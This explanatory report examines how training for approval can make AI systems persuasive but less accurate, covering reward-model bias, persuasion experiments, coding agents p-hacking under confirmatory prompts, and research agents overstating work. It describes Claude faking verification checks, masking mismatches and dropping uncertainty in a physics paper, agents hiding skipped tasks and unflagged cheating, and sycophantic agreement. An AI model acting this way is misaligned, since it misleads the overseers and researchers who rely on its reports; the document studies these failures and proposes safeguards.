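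Some of this bias can be removed. Fein and colleagues found the pattern of activity inside reward models that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. The models then scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on those they had got wrong, with no measurable loss on a general benchmark. So the models did hold some information about their own reliability, which their preference for confident answers had masked. The same method failed on sycophancy, because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with those who were mistaken.

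Written principles do not reliably stop a judge from favoring sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded it. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one consisted of named criteria with visible weights, so the researchers could see the problem and prevent undesirable traits from earning credit.

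### Training a chatbot to change minds

The experiments so far show what judges like, but not how optimising a system to influence people affects its accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

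With open Llama models, this selection made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, a small drop compared with two others. The most persuasive instruction the researchers tried was to argue with facts and evidence, but it reduced one GPT-4o version's share of accurate claims from 78% under other instructions to 62%. A GPT-4o version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions, so this comparison can't show that training for persuasion caused the differences.

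Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was associated with the number of checkable claims a model made, whether true or false, and that accuracy fell as models made more of them. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because a large Llama model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

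Models trained instead to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations became 4.9 points more accurate but no more persuasive. Learning from persuasive text is therefore not enough to make a model less truthful. Accuracy fell when the system picked replies for their predicted effect on the reader, which is closer to what RLHF does.

In June 2026, a team with several of the same members compared AI with expert persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more if they did well against the AI. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save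 the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

The advantage seems to come mainly from volume. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The people being persuaded were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

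### From political chats to expert review

The sizes of these effects probably don't transfer to the review of research. The participants were members of the public giving opinions on policy, where no answer is simply correct, and they talked for about 14 minutes with no particular reason to check anything. A reviewer usually reads a fixed document, which should have less influence than a conversation. In the 2025 study, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message with one model and 52% more with another. The experiments more closely resemble cases where an agent discusses its results with the researcher who approves them.

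Expertise should help too, but the evidence suggests it has to be in the relevant field. Eriksson's mathematically trained readers and Weisberg's neuroscientists resisted irrelevant material from their own fields. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, a fairly modest difference. A safety report may combine statistics, software engineering and claims about a model's internal workings. Few reviewers know all of these well, so an expert on one part may still be too easily impressed by the others.

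The effect of volume seems most likely to carry over, because checking takes time even for an expert. Suppose a reviewer has time to verify 12 claims, and one claim in the report is false. If the report makes 12 claims, she will find the false one. If it makes 37 and she picks which to check at random, she has a 32% chance of finding it. A good reviewer would improve her odds by checking the claims that matter most, unless the report's structure draws her attention elsewhere. Medical researchers use the term "spin" for one version of this, in which an abstract makes a trial look more favourable than its data justify.

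Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That may be too late to help, because training signals and decisions to release a model depend on the verdicts judges give at the time.

### When polish is a fair cue

Reviewers need not distrust good writing, since clear writing makes mistakes easier to see, as it did for a judge in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues. Researchers have also trained models to write solutions that are easier to check, so a developer can reward clarity that helps reviewers check the work.

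Surface features can also carry real information. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that reward models score longer answers higher partly because those answers contain more, and that correcting for length entirely would discard that information. In the tone experiment, outputs in complex, technical language had fewer factual errors than those in simple language (18.6% against 25.0%, again from small samples), but crowd-workers hardly used this clue. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that when they gave open models of different sizes the same general training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so persuasiveness was a fairly good guide to accuracy among those models.

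A cue like this works as long as sound work is more likely to have it than flawed work. Suppose 70% of reports are sound, and 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones are well written. A well-written report then has an 82% chance of being sound. If training for approval teaches the writer to polish flawed reports as often as sound ones, that chance falls to 70%, the same as for any report, but a reader who learned the old rule will still think it is 82%. If polishing a flawed report is easier than repairing it, polish could even become a sign of flaws. Confidence was already such a sign in the tone experiment, where the authoritative outputs had more errors than the cautious ones.

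A cue such as polish or confidence stops being a fair sign of good work once a writer can produce it without doing the work and is rewarded for producing it. A reader can't tell from a single report whether this has happened. A developer can test for it by giving judges the same findings in a plain, hedged version and in a confident, polished one. If the polished version scores higher, the judges are rewarding presentation, and training on their scores will produce more of it. The developer also needs to compare scores with known errors from time to time, because a cue that was fair for last year's model may not be fair for one trained on those scores.

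## Data analysis when the researcher wants a particular answer

The experiments on polish and confidence mostly changed how a text sounded. A data analysis can also win approval by giving the answer the reader hoped for, and an AI agent can often reach that answer without inventing anything.

### How true numbers can make a false finding

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Her survey asks about six areas, such as pensions, health and unemployment. She can measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by recent arrivals, and she can choose whether to include regions such as Eastern Europe. Each full set of choices is a specification, which gives one estimate. Six outcomes, two measures of immigration, three sets of countries and two statistical methods already allow 72 specifications, and she could defend most of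 them to a colleague.

Competent researchers can analyze the same data differently. When 73 research teams tested the same hypothesis on the same data, their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a similar exercise in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

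Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. P-hacking means trying different specifications of an analysis until one gives a significant result, then reporting that one. If there is no real effect, a single test has about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the hoped-for direction. The chance of at least one such result rises to 40% with 20 independent tests and 72% with 50. Specifications that share a dataset overlap, so they aren't independent and the true chance is lower, but an agent can run dozens in an afternoon.

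The resulting report misleads by presenting the best of fifty tests as if it were the only one. Every number in it may be correct, and a reviewer who reruns the code will get the same estimate. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates this kind of failure, in which an analyst lets something other than the evidence shape her conclusion, from incompetence, in which she reaches a false finding because she can't find the truth. Better statistical skills help with incompetence but may make the other kind of failure worse.

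### Where the agents resisted

Coding agents resist some pressure to p-hack. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on analyses from four papers, using eight prompts and running every combination ten times, for a total of 640 sessions. Under ordinary prompts, the agents usually kept to a standard analysis and behaved consistently. They tended to refuse when a prompt openly asked them to manufacture a result, but they became willing to search for larger estimates when the prompt presented trying other specifications as a legitimate way to explore the data.

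These refusals are better behaviour than one might have feared, and they should stop careless or openly dishonest requests. But the calculation is the same whether the prompt calls it fishing or exploration. A researcher who would never ask for fraud may well ask an agent to "explore some reasonable alternatives and see whether the effect shows up", so the refusals give the least protection to researchers who mean well but hope for a particular result.

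### The estimates stayed put and the verdict moved

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the immigration question to find out which part of an analysis such pressure changes. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT 5.5, each planned a study, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a conclusion without human help. They did this 20 times under each of three prompts. One was neutral, another told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, and the third, the confirmatory prompt, told it to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The hypothesis predicts a negative effect, so significantly negative estimates support it.

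| Prompt | Claude Code: estimates significantly negative | Claude Code: runs that declared support | Codex: estimates significantly negative | Codex: runs that declared support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 18.6% | 5 of 20 | 26.5% | 4 of 20 |
| Confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made little difference. The small changes in verdict are consistent with chance, and the average estimate hardly moved for either agent. Human teams with anti-immigration views, by contrast, had reported slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams. The confirmatory prompt, however, changed Claude Code's verdict from mostly no to almost always yes, while Codex, given the same prompt, largely kept its original verdict.

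Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lay in interpretation rather than estimation, but their measure can't fully separate the two. It averages every estimate in a run, so it doesn't change if an agent runs fifty models and bases its conclusion on the few that best support the hypothesis. Claude Code averaged 53 models per run. If 19% of them were significantly negative, it had about ten estimates it could cite for the hypothesis even under the neutral prompt. The biased prompt only had to change which estimates Claude Code relied on. That prompt also changed the models themselves, since the share that controlled for a country's type of welfare system fell from 65% to 25%. With 20 runs per prompt, the rise in the share of significantly negative estimates from 18.7% to 26.0% could be real even though the study couldn't distinguish it from noise.

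Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to plans that didn't state in advance what would count as support, but this explanation also needs a qualification. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 plans included such a rule, for example that at least four of six outcomes must show a significant negative effect, and none of those 11 runs declared support. Under the confirmatory prompt, only eight of the 20 plans included a rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one declared support. But 18 runs declared support in all, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so too. A rule therefore gives little protection if the agent writes it after reading what the researcher wants.

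In one of these runs, the AI loosened its standard after seeing the results, deciding that 16 of 18 estimates pointing the right way counted as support. The estimates came from overlapping data, so a single cause could have pushed them all in the same direction, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the count suggests. In another run, the AI acknowledged that its conclusion depended on the choice of summary, then chose the looser one over the test its own plan required, which was not significant.

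Even a stated belief sometimes influenced the analysis. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier version of the paper by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, describes a run in which Claude Code wrote that it expected support for the hypothesis and would therefore design a test more capable of detecting an effect. Claude Code formally reported that the test found no support, but its conclusion still pointed out that 16 of 20 estimates were negative. A reader who skimmed that conclusion might believe the hypothesis.

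Since the confirmatory prompt told the agent to select favourable results, Claude Code's 18 verdicts partly measure obedience. Alizadeh and colleagues do not treat them as evidence of deliberate deception. Codex's behaviour shows that a capable agent need not comply. However, the study covers only one question in one field, so it can't establish that Codex is safer elsewhere.

### More agents, more questions and an AI auditor

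Bertran and colleagues examined the same problem on a larger scale, with 4,946 runs across three datasets and four models. They fixed the quantity that each agent had to estimate, so the agents could not disagree by answering different questions. The prompts ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. The share of runs in which the agent declared support for the hypothesis differed between these two extremes by 34 percentage points on a question about television news and political views, and by 66 points on a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, much as in the immigration study.

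They also had another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit each run. It read the whole transcript, including the code and intermediate results, and rejected 23% of runs under the neutral prompt and 57% under the most aggressive one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed but did not close the gap between prompts. This is roughly what one would expect, because an auditor can recognise an invalid method or an overclaim, but many p-hacked analyses use methods that would be acceptable if the analyst had chosen them for another reason. The auditor also needed the transcript, because the final report alone would not have shown how many specifications the agent had tried and dropped.

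### When the agent has already seen the answer

A researcher can reveal the result she expects without stating a preference, for example by leaving a published article in the project folder. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex, running slightly older models, to reproduce 221 results from 54 papers using the original data and code. Ten results were missing necessary material, so the correct answer was that they could not be reproduced from what was provided. In a second condition the researchers added the published article, and in a third they also told the agents to look for results that matched it.

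| | Data and code only | With the article | With the article and a confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks correct | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks correct | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, all tasks correct | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex, impossible tasks correct | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents got the impossible tasks wrong, they tended to copy numbers from the article instead of reporting that the material was missing. The paper attributes this to the confirmatory prompt, which seems right for Codex. For Claude Code, the paper compares the 70% with the score from before the agent had the article. A fairer comparison is with 63.3%, and by that measure the prompt did no harm and having the published answer was enough to cause the problem. Each figure comes from three attempts at ten tasks, so the difference between 63.3% and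 70% is only two answers.

The overall scores show none of this. The confirmatory prompt improved Codex's total by making it persist through technical errors, so a developer who looked only at that total would have concluded that the prompt was a good idea. Models can also supply answers to mathematics problems that have none. In *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, GPT 5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36% of artificial problems that contained a contradiction.

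The confirmatory prompt moved Claude Code's results far more than Codex's in the immigration study, but hurt only Codex on the impossible tasks. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it would be unwise to pick one agent as the trustworthy analyst on this evidence.

These experiments changed what the agents read and didn't train them, so they can't show whether training for approval made the agents so accommodating. They do show behavior that such training could reinforce. If a researcher gives higher ratings to analyses that support her hypothesis, she can get more of them even if the agent's estimates hardly change.

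### From hypothesis to verdict

A researcher's hopes can influence the immigration analysis through how she describes the task. If she asks the agent to "show how immigration erodes support" rather than "test whether immigration affects support," she has already given it a direction. Her hopes can also influence the agent's decision about what to measure. Claude Code usually put both measures of immigration into the same model, while Codex usually analysed them separately, as all 20 human teams in the comparison did. There are good reasons for both approaches, so an agent that switched from one to the other because the result looked better could justify the switch.

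The agent can also steer the result through its choice of countries, survey years and control variables. A less obvious way is through its decision about when to stop. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run, and it ran 53. Extra checks are normally good, but if the agent keeps checking after a disappointing result and stops after a pleasing one, it is searching for the answer it wants. It can then choose the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, and finally the wording of the conclusion, since "most estimates were negative" and "most estimates were not significant" may both be true of the same table.

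The same steps occur in alignment research. In an invented example, a team hopes its new training method will reduce deception. An AI agent compares the old and new models in 400 test conversations each. In every conversation, the model has failed at a task and could lie about it. Another AI labels each conversation as deceptive or honest.

| Setting | Deceptive, old model | Deceptive, new model |
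|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30 of 150 | 17 of 150 |
| Customer service | 18 of 150 | 20 of 150 |
| Research reports | 12 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| All conversations | 60 of 400 | 54 of 400 |

Overall, deception fell from 15% to 13.5%, and chance would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. In coding, it fell by 43%, with a p-value of about 0.04. An agent that knows what the team wants could write that the method "substantially reduces deception in coding, the setting most relevant to deployment", and put the other results in an appendix. Every number would be correct, but the agent had three settings to choose from, and a standard correction for three tests would require a p-value below about 0.017. In research reports, which matter a good deal if the model will do safety research, deception rose from 12% to 17%, though that could also be chance.

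Unlike the survey researchers, this team can also reword the instructions to the AI that does the labelling. The wording can change whether vague answers, or false statements that the model may have believed, count as deceptive. *Language Model Hacking*, a commentary on two studies of AI labelling, notes that both found considerable room to reach a desired finding by adjusting such choices. If the agent tries five definitions of deception and keeps the one that shows the largest improvement, readers of the table can't tell that it tried the other four.

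### Which remedies hold up

Neutral prompts take almost no effort to write, and the evidence for them is decent. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of its runs, close to the 11% of human teams that did. Researchers probably don't need to hide their opinions, since stating a belief once had little effect. But Bertran and colleagues warn that explicit or repeated encouragement can steer an agent substantially, and in a long project a researcher may give that encouragement by replying with disappointment to each null result. According to the benchmark, neutral wording is also not enough if the expected answer is in the agent's files. An agent at an AI company could easily have access to the project proposal, a draft abstract and last month's promising results.

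Choosing the analysis in advance deals with the problem more directly, provided that someone other than the hopeful researcher's agent chooses it. The plan needs to name the main test and the rule for reaching a verdict, and the agent should not be able to revise either after seeing results. Bertran and colleagues tried something close to this. They gave AI analysts the documented specification of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so a detailed specification kept the estimates from varying much.

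*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers who use AI to label data commit in advance to an analysis that will run on the next model. They cannot tune the labelling instructions against a model that does not exist yet. In the deception example, the team would settle its definition now and apply it with a labeller released later. A safety team that has to decide about a release next week may not have time to wait.

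A fixed plan can also commit alignment researchers to a bad analysis, and they often learn what to look for only by reading transcripts. They can still explore half of the transcripts freely and keep the other half for a single test they have written down beforehand.

Reporting every specification would immediately expose the choice of coding over the other two settings, and an agent can now run all the alternatives with little effort. But as *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) points out, someone still has to decide what to conclude from the whole collection, and Claude Code's verdicts changed at that step. Counting how many specifications support each conclusion won't settle the question. In the immigration study, about a third of Claude Code's models matched another of its models on every choice the researchers recorded, so an agent could raise the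 count for a favourable result just by running close copies of the model that produced it.

An agent's full list may also leave out reasonable analyses that it never considered. Both agents rarely included Eastern Europe, while a quarter of the human teams did. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat an experiment that 164 human teams had done, and the AI results were distributed differently from the human results. Wide agreement among an agent's specifications is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent teams.

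Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their data and code, so that readers can at least see an instruction to select favourable results. Even a careful reading of a single run can't reveal whether the verdict depends on the hypothesis the agent was given, so a developer can also repeat the experimenters' comparison. It can give fresh copies of the agent the same data, ask some to test whether the new method reduces deception and others whether it increases deception, and compare the verdicts. If each group finds support for the hypothesis it received, the verdicts depend on the question and the developer should disregard them.

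## A physicist supervises a paper written by Claude

An AI agent analysing a survey can mislead its readers without getting a number wrong, because the data allow several reasonable analyses. A calculation in theoretical physics usually has one right answer, which should make false results easier to catch. In *Vibe physics* (2026), Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard professor who works on quantum field theory, describes having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write a whole research paper in that field in December 2025.

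### The problem and the rules

Schwartz picked the kind of problem he would give a second-year graduate student, with established methods and a clear goal. He was confident he could solve it himself, so he could check every step. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and the C-parameter is a number from 0 to 1 that describes the spray's shape. A spray of three particles can have a C-parameter of at most 3/4. Just above that value, where a fourth particle is needed, the usual approximation predicts a spike that grows without limit. The task was to get a sensible prediction by adding up the terms that cause the spike.

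The physicist first asked the leading models to write the paper from a single prompt, and all failed. He then coached Claude using only text prompts, without editing its files or pasting in his own calculations. His rules allowed him to pass on calculations by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini if he had prompted those models with text alone. The three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude wrote up each task in a separate file so that it could look up earlier results.

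By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. By 22 December, the draft looked professional and the plots matched expectations, and Schwartz then read it closely.

### From skipped tasks to faked checks

Simple checks were enough to find some failures. Claude announced that it was ready for the second stage after doing only 7 of the first stage's 14 tasks. Greenblatt describes agents that similarly stop early and claim to be done. Some formulas in the draft also differed from those in Claude's notes, and Claude found the differences when Schwartz told it to compare the files one by one.

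Other errors were harder to see because Claude had hidden the mismatches from which a researcher would normally notice them. When theory and simulation disagreed, it adjusted parameters until the plots matched, instead of looking for the mistake. After Schwartz questioned one term, Claude admitted that it had been "just masking the problem".

The next case was a plot with an uncertainty band, the shaded area that shows how far off a prediction might be. Schwartz had asked for a standard band that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude decided that one was too large and dropped it, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot didn't show that Claude had made these changes, and a reader would have thought the prediction more certain than it was.

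Claude also faked checks. When Schwartz asked it to verify that its formulas reduced to known results in simpler cases, it kept producing verification documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. A fake check can do more harm than a missing one, because a busy supervisor may trust it and stop looking for errors.

Schwartz writes that Claude faked results "hoping I wouldn't notice", but his evidence of what Claude did can't establish its motive. Claude's confessions ("I cheated!") don't establish it either, because he also found that Claude tended to give him the answer he seemed to want. The episode also can't show whether training for approval caused the behaviour. It does show that plots can look right to an expert, and win his provisional approval, while the work behind them is wrong.

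### The wrong formula at the centre

The most serious error was in the formula on which all the later results depended. The formula splits the prediction into factors for the initial collision, each of three jets (narrow sprays of particles) and low-energy radiation. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet factor from first principles. With that instruction, Claude fixed the formula and recalculated the results that depended on it.

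The draft of 22 December, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (2025), shows why the error was hard to catch. It took its jet factors from earlier work on two other measures of a spray's shape, for which only the mass of each jet matters. For the C-parameter, the direction in which a jet splits matters too, because the three jets lie in a plane and only a jet that splits out of that plane can push the C-parameter above 3/4.

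The draft's prediction for the troublesome terms nevertheless agreed with a 1997 calculation by Catani and Webber and with EVENT2, a standard simulation program. The published version, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), also agrees with both. Its corrected jet factors add a term containing ln 3, and its radiation factor adds an equal and opposite term. The two terms cancel in the quantity that these comparisons test, so a formula lacking both can still match.

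A third check was supposed to be a direct calculation of one property of the radiation. In the December draft, Claude gave the result as 12C_F + 2β₀ and called its agreement with a consistency condition "a nontrivial check" of the central formula. The published result is 2(2C_F + C_A) ln 3. C_F and C_A measure how strongly quarks and gluons radiate, and β₀ depends on the number of quark types. Earlier in the draft, Claude had written that the calculation involves one radiated gluon and must give a multiple of 2C_F + C_A. The number of quark types can't affect such a calculation, but the December result depends on it through β₀. That result is exactly what the consistency condition required, so Claude probably took it from the condition and presented it as calculated.

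### What caught the errors

Deriving results from first principles exposed another mistake besides the jet error. The draft had stated without derivation how low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter. When Schwartz told Claude to start from scratch, Claude found that the dependence was quadratic rather than linear.

Standard cross-checks also worked well, and each one revealed bugs. One is to confirm that the prediction does not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce to do the calculation. Claude did not know which checks to run, but once Schwartz named one, Claude finished it in about five minutes, while a student might need two weeks.

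Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check detailed write-ups of every calculation, and the models caught each other's errors. GPT also solved the hardest integral, which Claude then used. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he found a few cases where all of them had missed the same terms. None seemed able to correctly apply a standard procedure for removing infinities, and a stray log(4π) remained.

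Agreement between models is worth much less when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given error only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose all three always miss the same 10% of errors and miss the rest independently, with each still missing 20% overall. All three then miss about 10% of errors. A developer who measured each model separately could not tell the two cases apart.

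Claude tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz had to keep telling it to check again until it found nothing new. But when he pushed it to think hard about something, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. Because he understood the calculation, he could tell whether Claude was correcting a real error or just agreeing with him. A supervisor who didn't understand it might keep asking until Claude changed a correct result.

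### How good the paper is

Schwartz calls the final paper a valuable contribution with a new theorem and testable predictions, and says he can confirm that the main plot is correct. The work took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. He reports that other physicists are using the paper and that a follow-up project is comparing its predictions with experimental data.

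Nobody seems to have published an independent recalculation, but readers can check some of the printed steps, and not all of them are correct. In the published version, the derivation of the new contribution from the jets states that only the part of a split within the plane counts, then concludes that a split within the plane contributes nothing. The conclusion is right, since particles that all lie in one plane can never give a value above 3/4, but it contradicts the step before it. Where the paper combines the jets with the radiation, the leading terms have coefficients of +4 and −4 (in units of 2C_F + C_A), yet the paper gives their total as −8. A later step drops a factor of two, and the final coefficient agrees with Catani and Webber's.

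Because that coefficient is known to be right, these may be slips in the write-up that never affected the code or the plots. Still, an author can overlook such slips when the final answer is the expected one, and an expert reviewed the work without catching these.

The account covers one expert's experience with one project, so it can't show how often such errors occur. It was a guest post on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude and has since released newer models. Schwartz is also enthusiastic about AI. He predicted at a physics meeting in March 2026 that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years, as Chua (2026) reported in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*. He had little reason to exaggerate Claude's failures, so his list of errors is probably more reliable than his estimate of the time saved.

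### A disputed idea from GPT-5

A physics paper from the month before turned out less well. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, the physicist Stephen Hsu announced what he thought was the first published theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI, GPT-5. The article, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), appeared in Physics Letters B. In standard quantum mechanics, the law for how a system changes does not depend on the system's current state. The article proposes a test of whether theories that drop this rule conflict with relativity. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, considers that question a valid unsolved problem.

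In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Oppenheim argues that the test accepts theories whose interactions are local, meaning that they combine quantities at the same point in space, and rejects the others, whether or not they keep the standard rule. It therefore accepts a theory that, he says, two physicists had shown to conflict with relativity some 35 years earlier. His blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) first said that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics, and he added this more serious objection after a closer look.

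A second specialist, Diósi (2026), also rejects the article's central claim, but for a different reason. *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* argues that the modified equation stays consistent with relativity in the sense the article tests, even though such theories allow signals faster than light. Oppenheim holds that these theories do violate relativity. Because the two critics agree that the argument fails but disagree about the right answer, it would be premature to treat either critique as ground truth.

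The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* describes the protocol Hsu used, in which one model proposes an idea and a second checks it, and reports his warning that even experts can miss an AI's mistakes. When Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's article, none identified the flaw he had found. Once he pointed it out, GPT-5.1 replied that his challenge was "exactly the right one". That reply is weak support for Oppenheim, since a sycophantic model might have said the same about a mistaken objection.

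### What the checks relied on

Hsu's paper posed a conceptual problem, and the main risk was that a correct-looking calculation would answer the wrong question. Schwartz had to calculate a specified quantity, which he could have done himself in a few months. He also had a partial answer from 1997, a simulation program, consistency conditions that any correct answer must satisfy, and an accepted theory from which to derive each step. Even so, the draft with the wrong central formula matched both the 1997 answer and the simulation. He found the error because he knew enough physics to doubt a formula that looked natural, and he could confirm the error because the theory determines the jet factor.

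A reviewer may have none of this for an open alignment question. Suppose an AI agent argues that a model which behaves honestly in tests will also behave honestly when it has a real opportunity to do harm. The reviewer can rerun the tests and ask other models to criticise the argument. But researchers have no accepted theory that links the tests to the behaviour they care about, and they can't safely test that behaviour directly. If the agent borrowed the link from a setting where it holds, as Claude borrowed its jet factors, the reviewer might have no calculation to expose the mistake.

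## Research agents that overstate unfinished work

Schwartz found Claude's skipped tasks and faked checks because he read its draft closely and knew the physics. Someone who gives an agent a long project may read only its final report. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt described what he found when he checked the work behind such reports. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large projects where the agents worked unsupervised and no simple program could check the result.

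### Three gaps and the questions that exposed them

One project was to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", a language model's tendency to learn "A is B" but fail when asked for the same fact in reverse. Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to work autonomously and be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts of the project or did less than he had asked, without saying so in its output. Its reports on unfinished work often listed at length what it had done, sometimes with check marks, so a reader could easily assume that the list covered the whole assignment. When Greenblatt simply asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not.

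In another project, agents built a set of multi-hop questions, which a model should be able to answer only by first working out an intermediate fact. An invented example is "In which city was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", where the model must first identify Mary Shelley. The agents' first version gave away the intermediate answer, as if the question had included Shelley's name, so it didn't test whether a model could connect two facts. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the flaw at once.

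The third project wasted more of his time. Several agents had worked in parallel on raising a score, and Greenblatt had another model merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach scored much better because of blatant cheating. The model's summary contained enough detail for a careful reader to work this out, but it didn't flag the cheating. Greenblatt had the model tune the merged result before he learned about the cheating. When he asked about it, the model immediately confirmed it.

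In all three cases, a short question got an accurate answer, so the models could recognise the problem. This doesn't prove they had noticed it earlier, because the question may have prompted them to check for the first time. A question can also suggest that there is a problem. Greenblatt mentions that when he asked for a review "for issues", the AI sometimes assumed he had one in mind, and once it kept asking him where the issue was when there was none. Anyone who relies on such questions should also put them to agents that have finished their work, to see how often those agents report a gap that doesn't exist.

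Greenblatt writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct, obviously intentional way, but one of his examples comes close. He set up a check that let an agent stop only after it output a sentence saying it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes output this sentence when it was false.

### Apparent success and how training could reward it

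Greenblatt tentatively calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to appear to have done a task well, possibly at the expense of doing it well. He suspects it comes from a patchwork of habits that training rewarded, combined with something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models pursue it as a single, coherent goal, and he doesn't regard it as intentional sabotage.

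He thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If a grader can't verify every part of a long project, the agent may lose more reward for a part it tried and visibly failed than for one it left out without saying so.

Suppose a grader gives a report one point if it looks complete, half a point if it discloses a missing part, and zero if the grader notices an undisclosed gap. The hardest part of the task has a 30% chance of success. An agent that attempts it and honestly reports the outcome averages 0.65 points. An agent that skips it and doesn't say so averages 0.8 points if the grader notices 20% of such gaps. The honest agent scores higher only if the grader notices more than 35% of them.

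This fits the pattern Greenblatt saw. The problems were most common where a program could not easily check the work, and the agents tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong. OpenAI similarly attributed its o3 model's false claims about what it had done to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026).

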